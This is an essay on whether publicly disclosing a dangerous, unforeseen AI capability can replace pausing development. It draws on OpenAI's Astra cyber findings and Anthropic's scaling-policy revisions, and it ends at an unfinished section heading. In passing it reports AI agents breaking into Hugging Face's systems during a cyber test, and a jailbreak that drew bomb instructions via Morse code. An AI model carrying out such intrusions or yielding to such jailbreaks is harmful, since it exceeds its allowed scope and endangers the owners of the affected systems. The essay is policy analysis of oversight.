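# Whether disclosing surprising AI capabilities can substitute for pausing development

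## What counts as a surprising capability, a disclosure and a pause

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and sometimes find one they weren't trying to produce. They must then decide whether to pause development, disclose the ability, or do both. The question is whether disclosure can substitute for a pause.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to sell as a programming assistant. In the last week of testing, an engineer gives the model the code of a popular web browser and asks it to look for bugs. The model finds a flaw unknown to the browser's makers and writes a program that takes over the computer of anyone who opens a certain web page. Nobody trained the model to do this or forecast that it could. Release is three weeks away, a few hundred of the company's engineers already use the model every day, and training of a larger successor starts next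 month. The company could phone a government agency tonight or publish what it found. It could also cancel the release, take the model away from its engineers or not train the successor, but any of these would cost far more.

In August 2026, after a few days of tests on Astra, a model then in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The term comes from OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI disclosed its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work on Astra that did not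 yet meet stricter security rules.

A *surprising capability* is something a model can do that its developer neither intended nor predicted, and that is discovered during or after training. Astra only partly fits this definition. OpenAI had a policy for dangerous cyber skills from December 2023, so the company foresaw the kind of skill but not which model would have it or when.

### How a model gets a skill nobody aimed at

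The developer of a language model chooses the texts and tasks used in training, but not everything the model learns in order to do well on them. By contrast, a programmer who adds a feature to ordinary software knows what the feature is. In the first stage of training, the developer shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusts its internal numbers (the weights) so that it would do slightly better, repeating this an enormous number of times. Later stages use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned a high score. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

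Developers can forecast average performance quite well because the overall error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as models grow, but particular skills are harder to forecast. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this distinction to Ganguli and colleagues, who in 2022 contrasted predictable general improvement with specific abilities that surprise even a system's designers. One example is modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Small models appear unable to do it, but accuracy suddenly begins to climb once training passes about 10²² arithmetic operations.

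Some of that suddenness may come from how researchers score models, an objection Schaeffer and colleagues raised in 2023, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. A score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. For example, if a task counts as solved only when a model gets ten words in a row right, and the words are independent, a model that gets each word right half the time solves about one task in a thousand. At 80 percent per word it solves 11 percent of tasks, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent.

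A developer who tracked a smoother measure, one that gives partial credit, might have seen the leap coming, which matters for blame. It is less reassuring about danger, because a program that is nine-tenths of a working attack does not break into anything, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to the victim.

Some jumps remain even when the measure changes. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of a small open model called Pythia, training ten copies of each size from different random starting values. They looked for when in training each copy learned a simple skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability that a model gave to the right answer stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Probability is a smooth measure, so the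 scoring objection does not explain the jump. Copies of the same size learned the skill at different times, larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it. When the researchers imposed the later version's attention patterns (which earlier words the model uses to predict the next one) on the version before it, most of the skill appeared immediately.

The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters and the tricks were harmless, so the experiment does not establish how a skill like hacking arises. But it does suggest that a developer who knows the training recipe may still not know when a skill will appear.

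Outsiders also rarely have a way to check whether a skill was a surprise. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), for instance, raises the suspicion that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, got that ability from direct training on cyberattacks.

### Why testers find it late

Developers can't test for everything, so they decide beforehand what to look for. Anthropic builds its capability tests around "threat models", which are detailed scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen. In one, a model helps someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. The tests aren't designed to find skills that fall outside these scenarios. Testers can also make mistakes when assessing the skills they do look for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that, late in its evaluation process, the company found oversights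 that had put it at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities.

A test for one capability sometimes reveals another. OpenAI tested whether Astra could turn known flaws into attacks by giving it 20 recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model also found and used two flaws that were not yet known.

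Whether a test reveals a capability also depends heavily on how testers ask. They can simply pose a question, or they can refine the prompt, give the model a search engine and a place to run code, and add software that lets it plan and retry. People in the field call this work *elicitation*. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises findings from two testing organisations. Apollo Research observed that models which fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. METR found that, on certain multi-step tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions did. A finding that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to the set-up in which it was tested, and a model that was safe can become dangerous without retraining if somebody writes better software around it.

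Ordinary users run their own experiments too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a behavior discovered only after release. The second *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says new capabilities are often hard to predict "even for developers".

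Confirming a surprising capability can take time, even after the first sign of it. OpenAI's position on 7 August was that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra did. A developer that waits for certainty before disclosing or pausing may wait weeks while the model stays in use.

### What there is left to stop

If the discovery comes during training, the skill may still be growing, and a halt can stop that growth. A halt can also prevent accidents inside the laboratory, because a model in RL training is already running code and using tools. Earlier in 2026, AI agents demonstrated this risk when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running one of OpenAI's cyber tests.

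After training, the capability is stored in the model's weights. The developer can keep the model from customers and its own staff, but a thief could still copy the weights. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch off access, though it cannot undo what users have already done. If it published the weights for download, it cannot recall them. At every stage, the developer can still decline to build a stronger model.

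A *pause* is a temporary stop to training, use inside the company (*internal deployment*), release, or building the next larger model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused each of these in some form, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes most of those pauses.

| Pause in | What it prevents | What it leaves in place | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
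| Training | Further growth of the skill; accidents during training | Versions already saved, and their use | Two-week halt to RL on its latest models meant for release |
| Internal deployment | Harm through the company's own staff and networks | The weights, which a thief could copy | Stop to Astra work that fell short of the new security rules |
| Release | Misuse by customers | Training and internal use | Delay to Astra's release |
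| The next larger model | A stronger form of the skill | The present model in all its uses | Largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August |

The last row fits only approximately, because the run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI did not describe as larger. None of these stops was total, and smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. The two-week halt was a response to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to Astra's test results.

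Pauses also differ in what ends them. A two-week pause ends on a set date, while the pause in OpenAI's framework ends when a condition is met. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the company promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would allow development to resume before those safeguards are built and working.

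### What a company tells, and whom

In a *disclosure*, a company tells outsiders what a model can do and how the company found out. A minimal disclosure states only that the capability exists. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August came close to this, describing "significant advancements" without giving scores. A fuller disclosure adds evidence, as OpenAI did on 1 September when it reported a perfect score on one test of attack-writing and described a complete attack on a well-defended browser. Anthropic's *Risk Reports*, its recurring public assessments of the dangers its models pose and its reasons for proceeding, also count as disclosures.

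Readers who are given evidence still depend on the company's own tests. Access to the model reduces that dependence, because outsiders can run tests the company did not think of. OpenAI promised government agencies and selected safety organisations access to Astra. Access can be a single visit or a standing arrangement, such as that of an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer.

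A disclosure can include too much detail. The Singapore Consensus notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. A full account of how testers got a model to write an attack would give readers much of what they need to do the same.

A disclosure's audience matters as much as its content. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the US administration it planned to delay Astra. OpenAI also told the public through its website and began reporting the two V8 flaws to the people who maintain that software. These recipients differ in their *power to act*, meaning the legal authority, practical ability and time to reduce the danger. The maintainers can repair V8, while members of the public can do little more than install the update when it comes.

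Disclosing a capability is also different from disclosing misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, covers models that act against their developer's intentions. A perfectly obedient model can still have a dangerous skill, and the concern then is who is instructing it.

### Two senses of responsibility, and four duties

*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to see that something does or does not happen. A woman who notices that one of her front steps has rotted has a duty to see that nobody gets hurt on it. *Backward-looking responsibility* is being answerable for what has happened. If the postman later puts a foot through the step and breaks an ankle, her responsibility for the injury usually depends on whether she knew or should have known about the step (the knowledge condition) and could have done something about it (the control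 condition).

Neglect of a duty and an injury can each occur without the other. If she did nothing about the stairs but the postman happened to be on holiday, she neglected her duty and nobody was hurt. If he broke his ankle after climbing over a rope she had put across the stairs, she may still have done all she had to.

A homeowner with a rotten step has a forward-looking responsibility to deal with it: she can close the stairs, put up a sign, or replace the board. If somebody falls anyway, she may owe an explanation, an apology or the doctor's bill. A developer that finds a dangerous capability faces the same four possible duties: to stop, to warn, to reduce the danger, and to answer for the result. The sign fulfills the duty to warn. Whether it fulfills any of the others depends on who reads it and what they can do about the step. A homeowner who treats the sign as if it had repaired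 the step is doing something like *responsibility laundering*, which means using a procedure such as disclosure to appear relieved of a responsibility one still has.

### Whether surprise alone is a reason to stop

People disagree about whether a developer must stop merely because a model has surprised it. OpenAI's promise to halt depends on how dangerous a capability is, so an unforeseen skill below the Critical level does not trigger it. Anthropic committed to pausing training if capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In its revised framework, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company's position in August was that its most capable models would need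 no pause as long as the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed.

A surprising capability seems to be more a reason to doubt the existing safety case than a sufficient reason to pause. A developer that failed to predict one skill should arguably trust its other assurances about the same model a little less. But developers are often surprised by their models, mostly in harmless ways, such as when a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at chess. A rule that halted training after every surprise would halt nearly all training. How much of a pause the doubt justifies depends on how dangerous the newly found skill is.

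OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model, whether or not anything unexpected has turned up. A surprise would then count as a gap in the documentation, and the run would wait until the gap was filled.

The question about disclosure is conditional, so we can consider it without settling this dispute. If finding a dangerous capability gives a developer some duty, whether to stop, warn, reduce the danger or answer for what follows, how much of that duty can the developer fulfil by telling people about the capability?

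## What a pause does, what a disclosure does, and when one can replace the other

If the company in the browser example cancels its release and takes the model away from its engineers, neither customers nor staff can use it to break into anyone's computer. The company can do this alone, whether or not anyone else reads or believes its findings.

A pause also gives the browser's makers time to repair the flaw and testers time to look for other skills they missed. It gives outsiders evidence that the company believes the test result, because a company that wasn't worried would have little reason to give up three months of sales. Economists call this a *costly signal*. A published warning is weaker evidence because any company can afford to write one.

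A disclosure reduces danger only if other people act on it, because the model itself stays as dangerous as it was. But those people can reduce risks that the company can't. If one developer's model has learned to attack browsers, its rivals' models may be only months behind, and the first company couldn't stop them by cancelling its own release. A government that hears the warning could test all the models, and a hospital could update its computers before the attacks begin. Disclosure also exposes the company's decision to criticism. An outside engineer might notice that a planned safeguard is easy to get around, or a journalist might ask why several hundred employees still have the model.

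### A comparison with invented numbers

Some made-up numbers help show what the choice depends on. Suppose that AI hacking poses 100 units of risk over the next year, 40 from the developer and 60 from its rivals. The developer pauses both release and internal deployment, which removes 90 percent of its own share, or 36 units. But some of the customers it turns away will go to rivals. If the added risk from rivals offsets half of that reduction, the net reduction is 18 units.

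For a disclosure to work, four things have to go right. Somebody must understand the warning (a chance of 0.8), it must reach a person with authority (0.7), that person must decide to act (0.5), and the action must come in time (0.5). Each figure is the chance of a step succeeding if the earlier ones did, so we can multiply them:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14

Even on the generous assumption that a warning which gets through all four steps removes the whole danger, including the part that comes from rivals, disclosure removes 14 units of danger on average, compared with 18 for the pause. The pause is only narrowly ahead, and fairly small changes in the assumptions would reverse the result.

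| Assumptions | Units removed by pause | Units removed by disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals make up nothing | 36 | 14 |
| Rivals make up half | 18 | 14 |
| Rivals make up three-quarters | 9 | 14 |
| Rivals make up half; developer's share is 20 units, not 40 | 9 | 14 |
| Rivals make up half; chance of acting in time is 0.9 | 18 | 25 |
| Rivals make up half; chance of reaching someone with authority is 0.1 | 18 | 2 |

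Disclosure does better when the developer is a small part of the problem, when rivals would quickly fill the gap left by a pause, or when the recipients have the power to act. It does very badly when the recipients have no authority, however well they understand the warning. The estimate of 14 is optimistic. A government that acts in time might remove only half the danger, lowering the figure to 7, and a careless disclosure could add danger by showing criminals that an attack is possible.

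The developer can also do both. After the pause, 82 units remain, and if disclosure removes 14 percent of those, the total reduction is about 29. That figure leaves out the extra time the pause gives the people who receive the warning. If that time raises their chance of acting soon enough from 0.5 to 0.9, the total rises to about 39, more than the 32 from adding the two separate results. If the costly signal also raises the chance that they decide to act from 0.5 to 0.7, the total is about 47. Disclosure may also make the pause more effective, since rivals who learn of the danger might stop too instead of taking the developer's customers.

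### What the sum leaves out

A driver who discovers that her new car's brakes sometimes fail can protect the people on her route by parking it. If thousands of other people own the same model, reporting the fault to the safety regulator might get all those cars recalled, so the report would probably prevent more deaths than parking. Even so, hardly anyone would think that reporting the fault entitles her to drive the car home.

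The sum gives equal weight to a unit of risk from the developer and a unit from a rival. Many people think the two should count differently, because a person has a stronger duty not to endanger others than to prevent strangers from doing so. If that is right, disclosure could remove more danger than a pause and still fail to replace it. The developer would be obliged to pause because of its own 40 units of risk, and also to warn others because of the remaining 60.

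The sum also omits any good the model would have done. Programmers could use a model that finds browser flaws to fix the flaws, and a long pause would prevent them from doing so.

Disclosure comes closest to replacing a pause when the developer has almost nothing left to pause. If the developer has already locked the model away, isn't training a successor, and mainly fears that others will soon build something similar, then it adds almost no danger itself, and a warning is most of what it can offer. Disclosure could also work if the recipient is able and willing to order a stop, but then the danger falls because someone has imposed a pause.

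### How Anthropic exchanged a pause for a report

In February 2026 Anthropic made a substitution of this kind in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. The company called it a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, acknowledged that its biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause.

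The old commitment always had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. So even the old policy allowed Anthropic, as an exception, to carry on and tell the government about the danger.

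Anthropic replaced the implied pause with a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed one of these goals ahead of schedule, an automated system for finding ways around its own biological-weapons safeguards.

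Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to describe in each Risk Report every way it thinks its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards in place. The company must then estimate the danger that remains, give an overall assessment, and explain whether and why the benefits justify that danger. It must also review its conduct since the last report, including any roadmap goals it missed.

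If Anthropic concludes that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its report must also compare the company with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and list the steps it took to alert the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve such a report. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve other reports themselves.

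These rules are a poor fit for some surprising capabilities. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal deployment poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but only if the risks come from the model acting against human intentions or from the automation of AI research. An unreleased model's ability to attack browsers wouldn't trigger that deadline unless Anthropic judged that it increased one of those two risks. Even when the deadline applies, the model could stay in use for the full 30 days. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

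Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its help has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers see a nearly complete text and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release. When the policy came out, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its models didn't yet require such a review.

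Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and on 2 December 2026 the company's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes to pauses and reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the implied pause; adds Risk Reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Makes clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
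| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the trust request outside reviews and gives it a veto over the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Refines the rules for analyses published between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Makes Anthropic disclose each redaction; guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

In the current version, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but it promises to delay in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first is when it is clearly ahead of every competitor. The second is when all its competitors can show that they have contained the danger and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation covers the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

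### Whether a lone pause hands the lead to careless rivals

That gap follows from Anthropic's main argument for the change. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

The warning is that rivals could make a pause harmful overall, not just less useful. In the invented example, a pause removes 36 units, and it still helps if rivals put back half or even nine-tenths of them. It does harm only if they put back more than 36. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to companies with much weaker safeguards, or if the paused company lost its influence over how others behave.

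How likely this is depends largely on how long the pause lasts. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic evidently thought it could accept a delay of that length without waiting for anyone else.

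RogerDearnaley, a commenter on that post, defends the refusal to stop altogether. He argues that if AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic moving quickly, and only 60 percent if anyone else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But the same figures can support a short pause. Suppose six weeks of extra safety work raises Anthropic's odds from 80 to 85 percent but might make it lose the lead permanently. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of losing the lead is below one in five. A year-long pause might improve the odds further, but it would make losing the lead much more likely.

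A company's own estimate of how much safer it is than its competitors also deserves some suspicion, because people tend to work at developers they trust. If the staff at each of three companies believe theirs is the careful one, none of the three will pause, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

The argument therefore supports a joint pause better than it supports carrying on. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the problem is real, but think that by its own logic the company should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky answered that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares (So8res) is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances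 that seem to make it necessary. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic had floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The company thought this would require the leading laboratories to join and a credible way to check on them.

### Whether a pause rewards not finding the danger

Anthropic also argues that thresholds can discourage honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed one triggers expensive safeguards or a pause, the people responsible for declaring it have a reason not to. They may even convince themselves that the model falls short of the threshold.

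This can happen without anyone lying, because the evidence is often unclear. Anthropic gives the example of biology, where by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge. The company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway in cases like this, which suggests that a company can resist the temptation when the burden is bearable.

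A judgement from the same month shows how much can depend on such calls. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control if a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. This doesn't prove bad faith, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though the policy didn't require one. But the company was judging its own model, and a different answer could have burdened it considerably.

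Developers therefore have an incentive not to look for surprising capabilities, but dropping the pause is only one way to deal with it. Drivers who have blackouts have a similar incentive to hide them, and we deal with that by having a doctor make the diagnosis, not by letting drivers who report blackouts keep driving. A developer could likewise let outsiders, perhaps embedded evaluators, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

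It could also make some pauses routine, so that they don't depend on a finding. Anthropic has begun to try this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making later models more capable. The wait lasts the full 14 days even if testers find nothing alarming.

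A reporting rule still gives a company some reason to interpret the evidence favorably, because publishing an alarming report can bring regulators, lawsuits and bad press. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Under version 3.0, it can still use that argument to justify going ahead, but it must make it publicly and get the board's approval.

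### What a report fails to signal

Williams and Freund were worried about losing the pause commitment mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have "galvanized action" on the problem of competing companies. They predict that if Anthropic concludes in a Risk Report that the risk is unacceptable but still defends its decision to release, that "will not trigger the same reaction".

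This seems right, because readers notice how a company responds to its own finding. If a restaurant posted a notice that its kitchen was dangerously dirty but kept serving dinner, most customers would conclude that the problem wasn't serious. In the invented calculation, a developer that discloses a danger and carries on as before probably lowers the chance that an official who hears the warning will act on it. That loss may be larger than the gain from making the report more detailed.

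Pauses can be weak signals too. Anthropic also put off the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and its shares went up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, links the rise to the announcement. If investors reward a company for pausing, outsiders can infer less about how worried it is. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the training delay was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining one group of models might have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need to see the company's training schedule to tell whether a pause delayed any planned work.

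Some critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. Its defenders can point to the escape clause, which made the commitment conditional, and to the fact that Anthropic always said it would revise the policy. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund observe that many people thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic also rewrote the policy rather than invoking the clause, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

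Whether or not we call this a broken promise, it makes disclosure less effective. A report is useful only if people believe it, and they have less reason to trust a company's description of its future safeguards if the company dropped an earlier commitment when keeping it looked too burdensome. Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic largely evaluates itself, since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

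They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably after an initially negative reaction. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They also valued the new information about models in internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise rarely get. If they are right that Anthropic wouldn't have paused, the public lost less than it seems when reports replaced the commitment. But that gives no reason to think a report can substitute for a pause that a company would actually carry out.

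### Amodei's case for slowing down

Within seven months of the change, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the company and its competitors had to slow down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions the August Risk Report as part of Anthropic's efforts to inform the public. He then argues that dealing with the risks will take more than investment in prevention, and that developers "must slow the pace" at which they make models more capable.

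Two developments had persuaded Amodei. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. AI agents had also broken into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

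He also explained why he hadn't supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out serious attacks, so researchers couldn't have learned much about those dangers by studying the models, but by 2026 they could. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. A Risk Report doesn't provide that time by itself. It can reveal that safety research is falling behind, but the research will catch up only if it speeds up or the models improve more slowly.

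In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He proposed laws that would require companies to assess their risks and submit to testing, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

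Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with several of these proposals but does not share the optimism behind them. Amodei hopes that Anthropic can draw other companies into a "race to the top" by setting a good example while staying near the front of the field. Mowshowitz replies that this also draws them into a faster race to build superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, doubts that a company in Anthropic's position can race ahead and then slow down when it matters, because its lead may be less than a month.

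Amodei concedes in his essays that reporting alone is not enough. If Risk Reports could replace a slowdown, Anthropic would not have needed to delay its next model by six weeks. That delay also weakens the argument about competition from rivals, at least as an objection to short pauses, because Anthropic delayed alone.

He didn't concede that a dangerous discovery obliges a company to stop. He said explicitly that Anthropic had chosen the delay to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Two days after the essay appeared, Anthropic's policy still had no general rule requiring the company to pause when it finds a danger it can't yet control.

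## How a warning can shift moral responsibility

Suppose the company in the browser example warns a government agency but lets its engineers keep using the model. An official writes down the details and does nothing more. Two weeks later, one of the engineers uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The official seems partly responsible, because she knew about the danger. Is the company any less responsible than if it had given no warning?

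### Knowledge, control and the power to act

As with the rotten step, whether the official is responsible usually depends on the knowledge condition and the control condition, and failing to meet either is an excuse. A host who serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy isn't to blame if he didn't know about the allergy and had no reason to ask. A woman who sees somebody drowning far from shore isn't to blame for failing to save him if she can't swim.

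The company's call gives the official knowledge, so she can no longer plead ignorance. The same would be true if the company had emailed her and she had never opened the message, because reading such messages is part of her job. But the call gives her no new control. If her agency can't make the company do anything and can't protect the hospital, she is in much the same position as the woman on the beach.

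The call also takes an excuse away from the company, which might otherwise have argued later that nobody there had understood the test results. Now there is a dated record that it knew, so the company will be easier to blame if it carries on and someone gets hurt.

How much control the recipient of a warning has depends on its authority, ability and time to act, and it may lack any one of these while having the other two. Suppose a dam operator finds a crack and expects the wall to fail by evening. She could phone the schoolteacher in the village below, who has no authority to order an evacuation. The mayor has the authority, but he can't get people out because the only bridge has washed away and he has no boats. A governor with helicopters has both the authority and the ability, but won't have time if the operator waits until the wall is breaking.

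A government agency can fall short in the same ways. It may have the staff to test a model but no legal power to forbid its use, or the legal power but nobody who can tell whether the test results are alarming. Even an agency with both the power and the expertise can't do much if it learns about the model the night before release.

The more people can do about a danger, the greater their duty to act. The schoolteacher can't order anyone to leave, but she can lead her pupils uphill and knock on doors, and she would deserve blame for staying at her desk. The operator partly determines how much her listeners can do, since she decides whom to call, how early, and how much to tell them. If she has the governor's number and calls only the school, she is responsible for that choice. She can also open the spillway to lower the water herself, and warning others doesn't remove her duty to do so.

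### Why blame is not a fixed quantity

The company may remain just as responsible after the official becomes responsible too. In his 1985 paper "Sharing Responsibility", the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that responsibility is divided like a pie, with each person's slice shrinking as more people become responsible. If two lifeguards see a swimmer in trouble and both go on playing cards, each is as blameworthy as he would have been alone.

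Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total that is divided among the people responsible. The idea that it does may be appealing because compensation works that way. If a swimmer survives with a £9,000 hospital bill and the lifeguards owe compensation, each lifeguard pays less when more of them contribute.

Some philosophers agree with Zimmerman that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people like a pie, but disagree with him about particular cases. If two poisoners each supply half of a lethal dose, perhaps each is less responsible for the death than someone who supplied all of it. But if so, it is because each supplied less poison, and his responsibility would be just as low if the other half had fallen into the glass by accident. In the hospital case, the company trained the model, kept it running and gave its engineers access, exactly as it would have if nobody had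 answered the phone.

The company might reply that the official had a chance to prevent the harm and chose not to, so the last decision was hers. In a second 1985 paper, "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility", Zimmerman argued that another person's later choice does not in itself relieve the people who acted earlier of responsibility. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, gives the example of a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. If the vandal escapes, the victims can demand compensation from the worker. The worker's carelessness doesn't make the vandal less responsible, and Bazargan-Forward thinks the vandal has also wronged the worker by making him a contributor to the crime.

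Anglo-American criminal law often takes a different view. Bazargan-Forward quotes the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré on the principle that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of responsibility. The company would have trouble using even this principle, because the official, unlike the vandal, only failed to stop what the company was already doing.

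A better reason to think that people who act earlier are sometimes less to blame is that their acts are sometimes less likely to cause harm. Suppose that leaving the keys in the bulldozer creates a 10 percent chance of a joyride, and that a joyride has a 50 percent chance of damaging something. The worker imposes a 5 percent risk on the neighbours, and the vandal imposes a 50 percent risk. The worker's act is less bad because it was less dangerous, and no blame has passed from him to the vandal.

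Disclosure can reduce a developer's responsibility in the same way. If the official could and probably would prevent an attack on the hospital, a company that calls her exposes the hospital to less risk than one that keeps quiet. If she can't do anything, the hospital is in as much danger as before the call, and the company is just as responsible for that danger.

### Scanlon's hazardous waste

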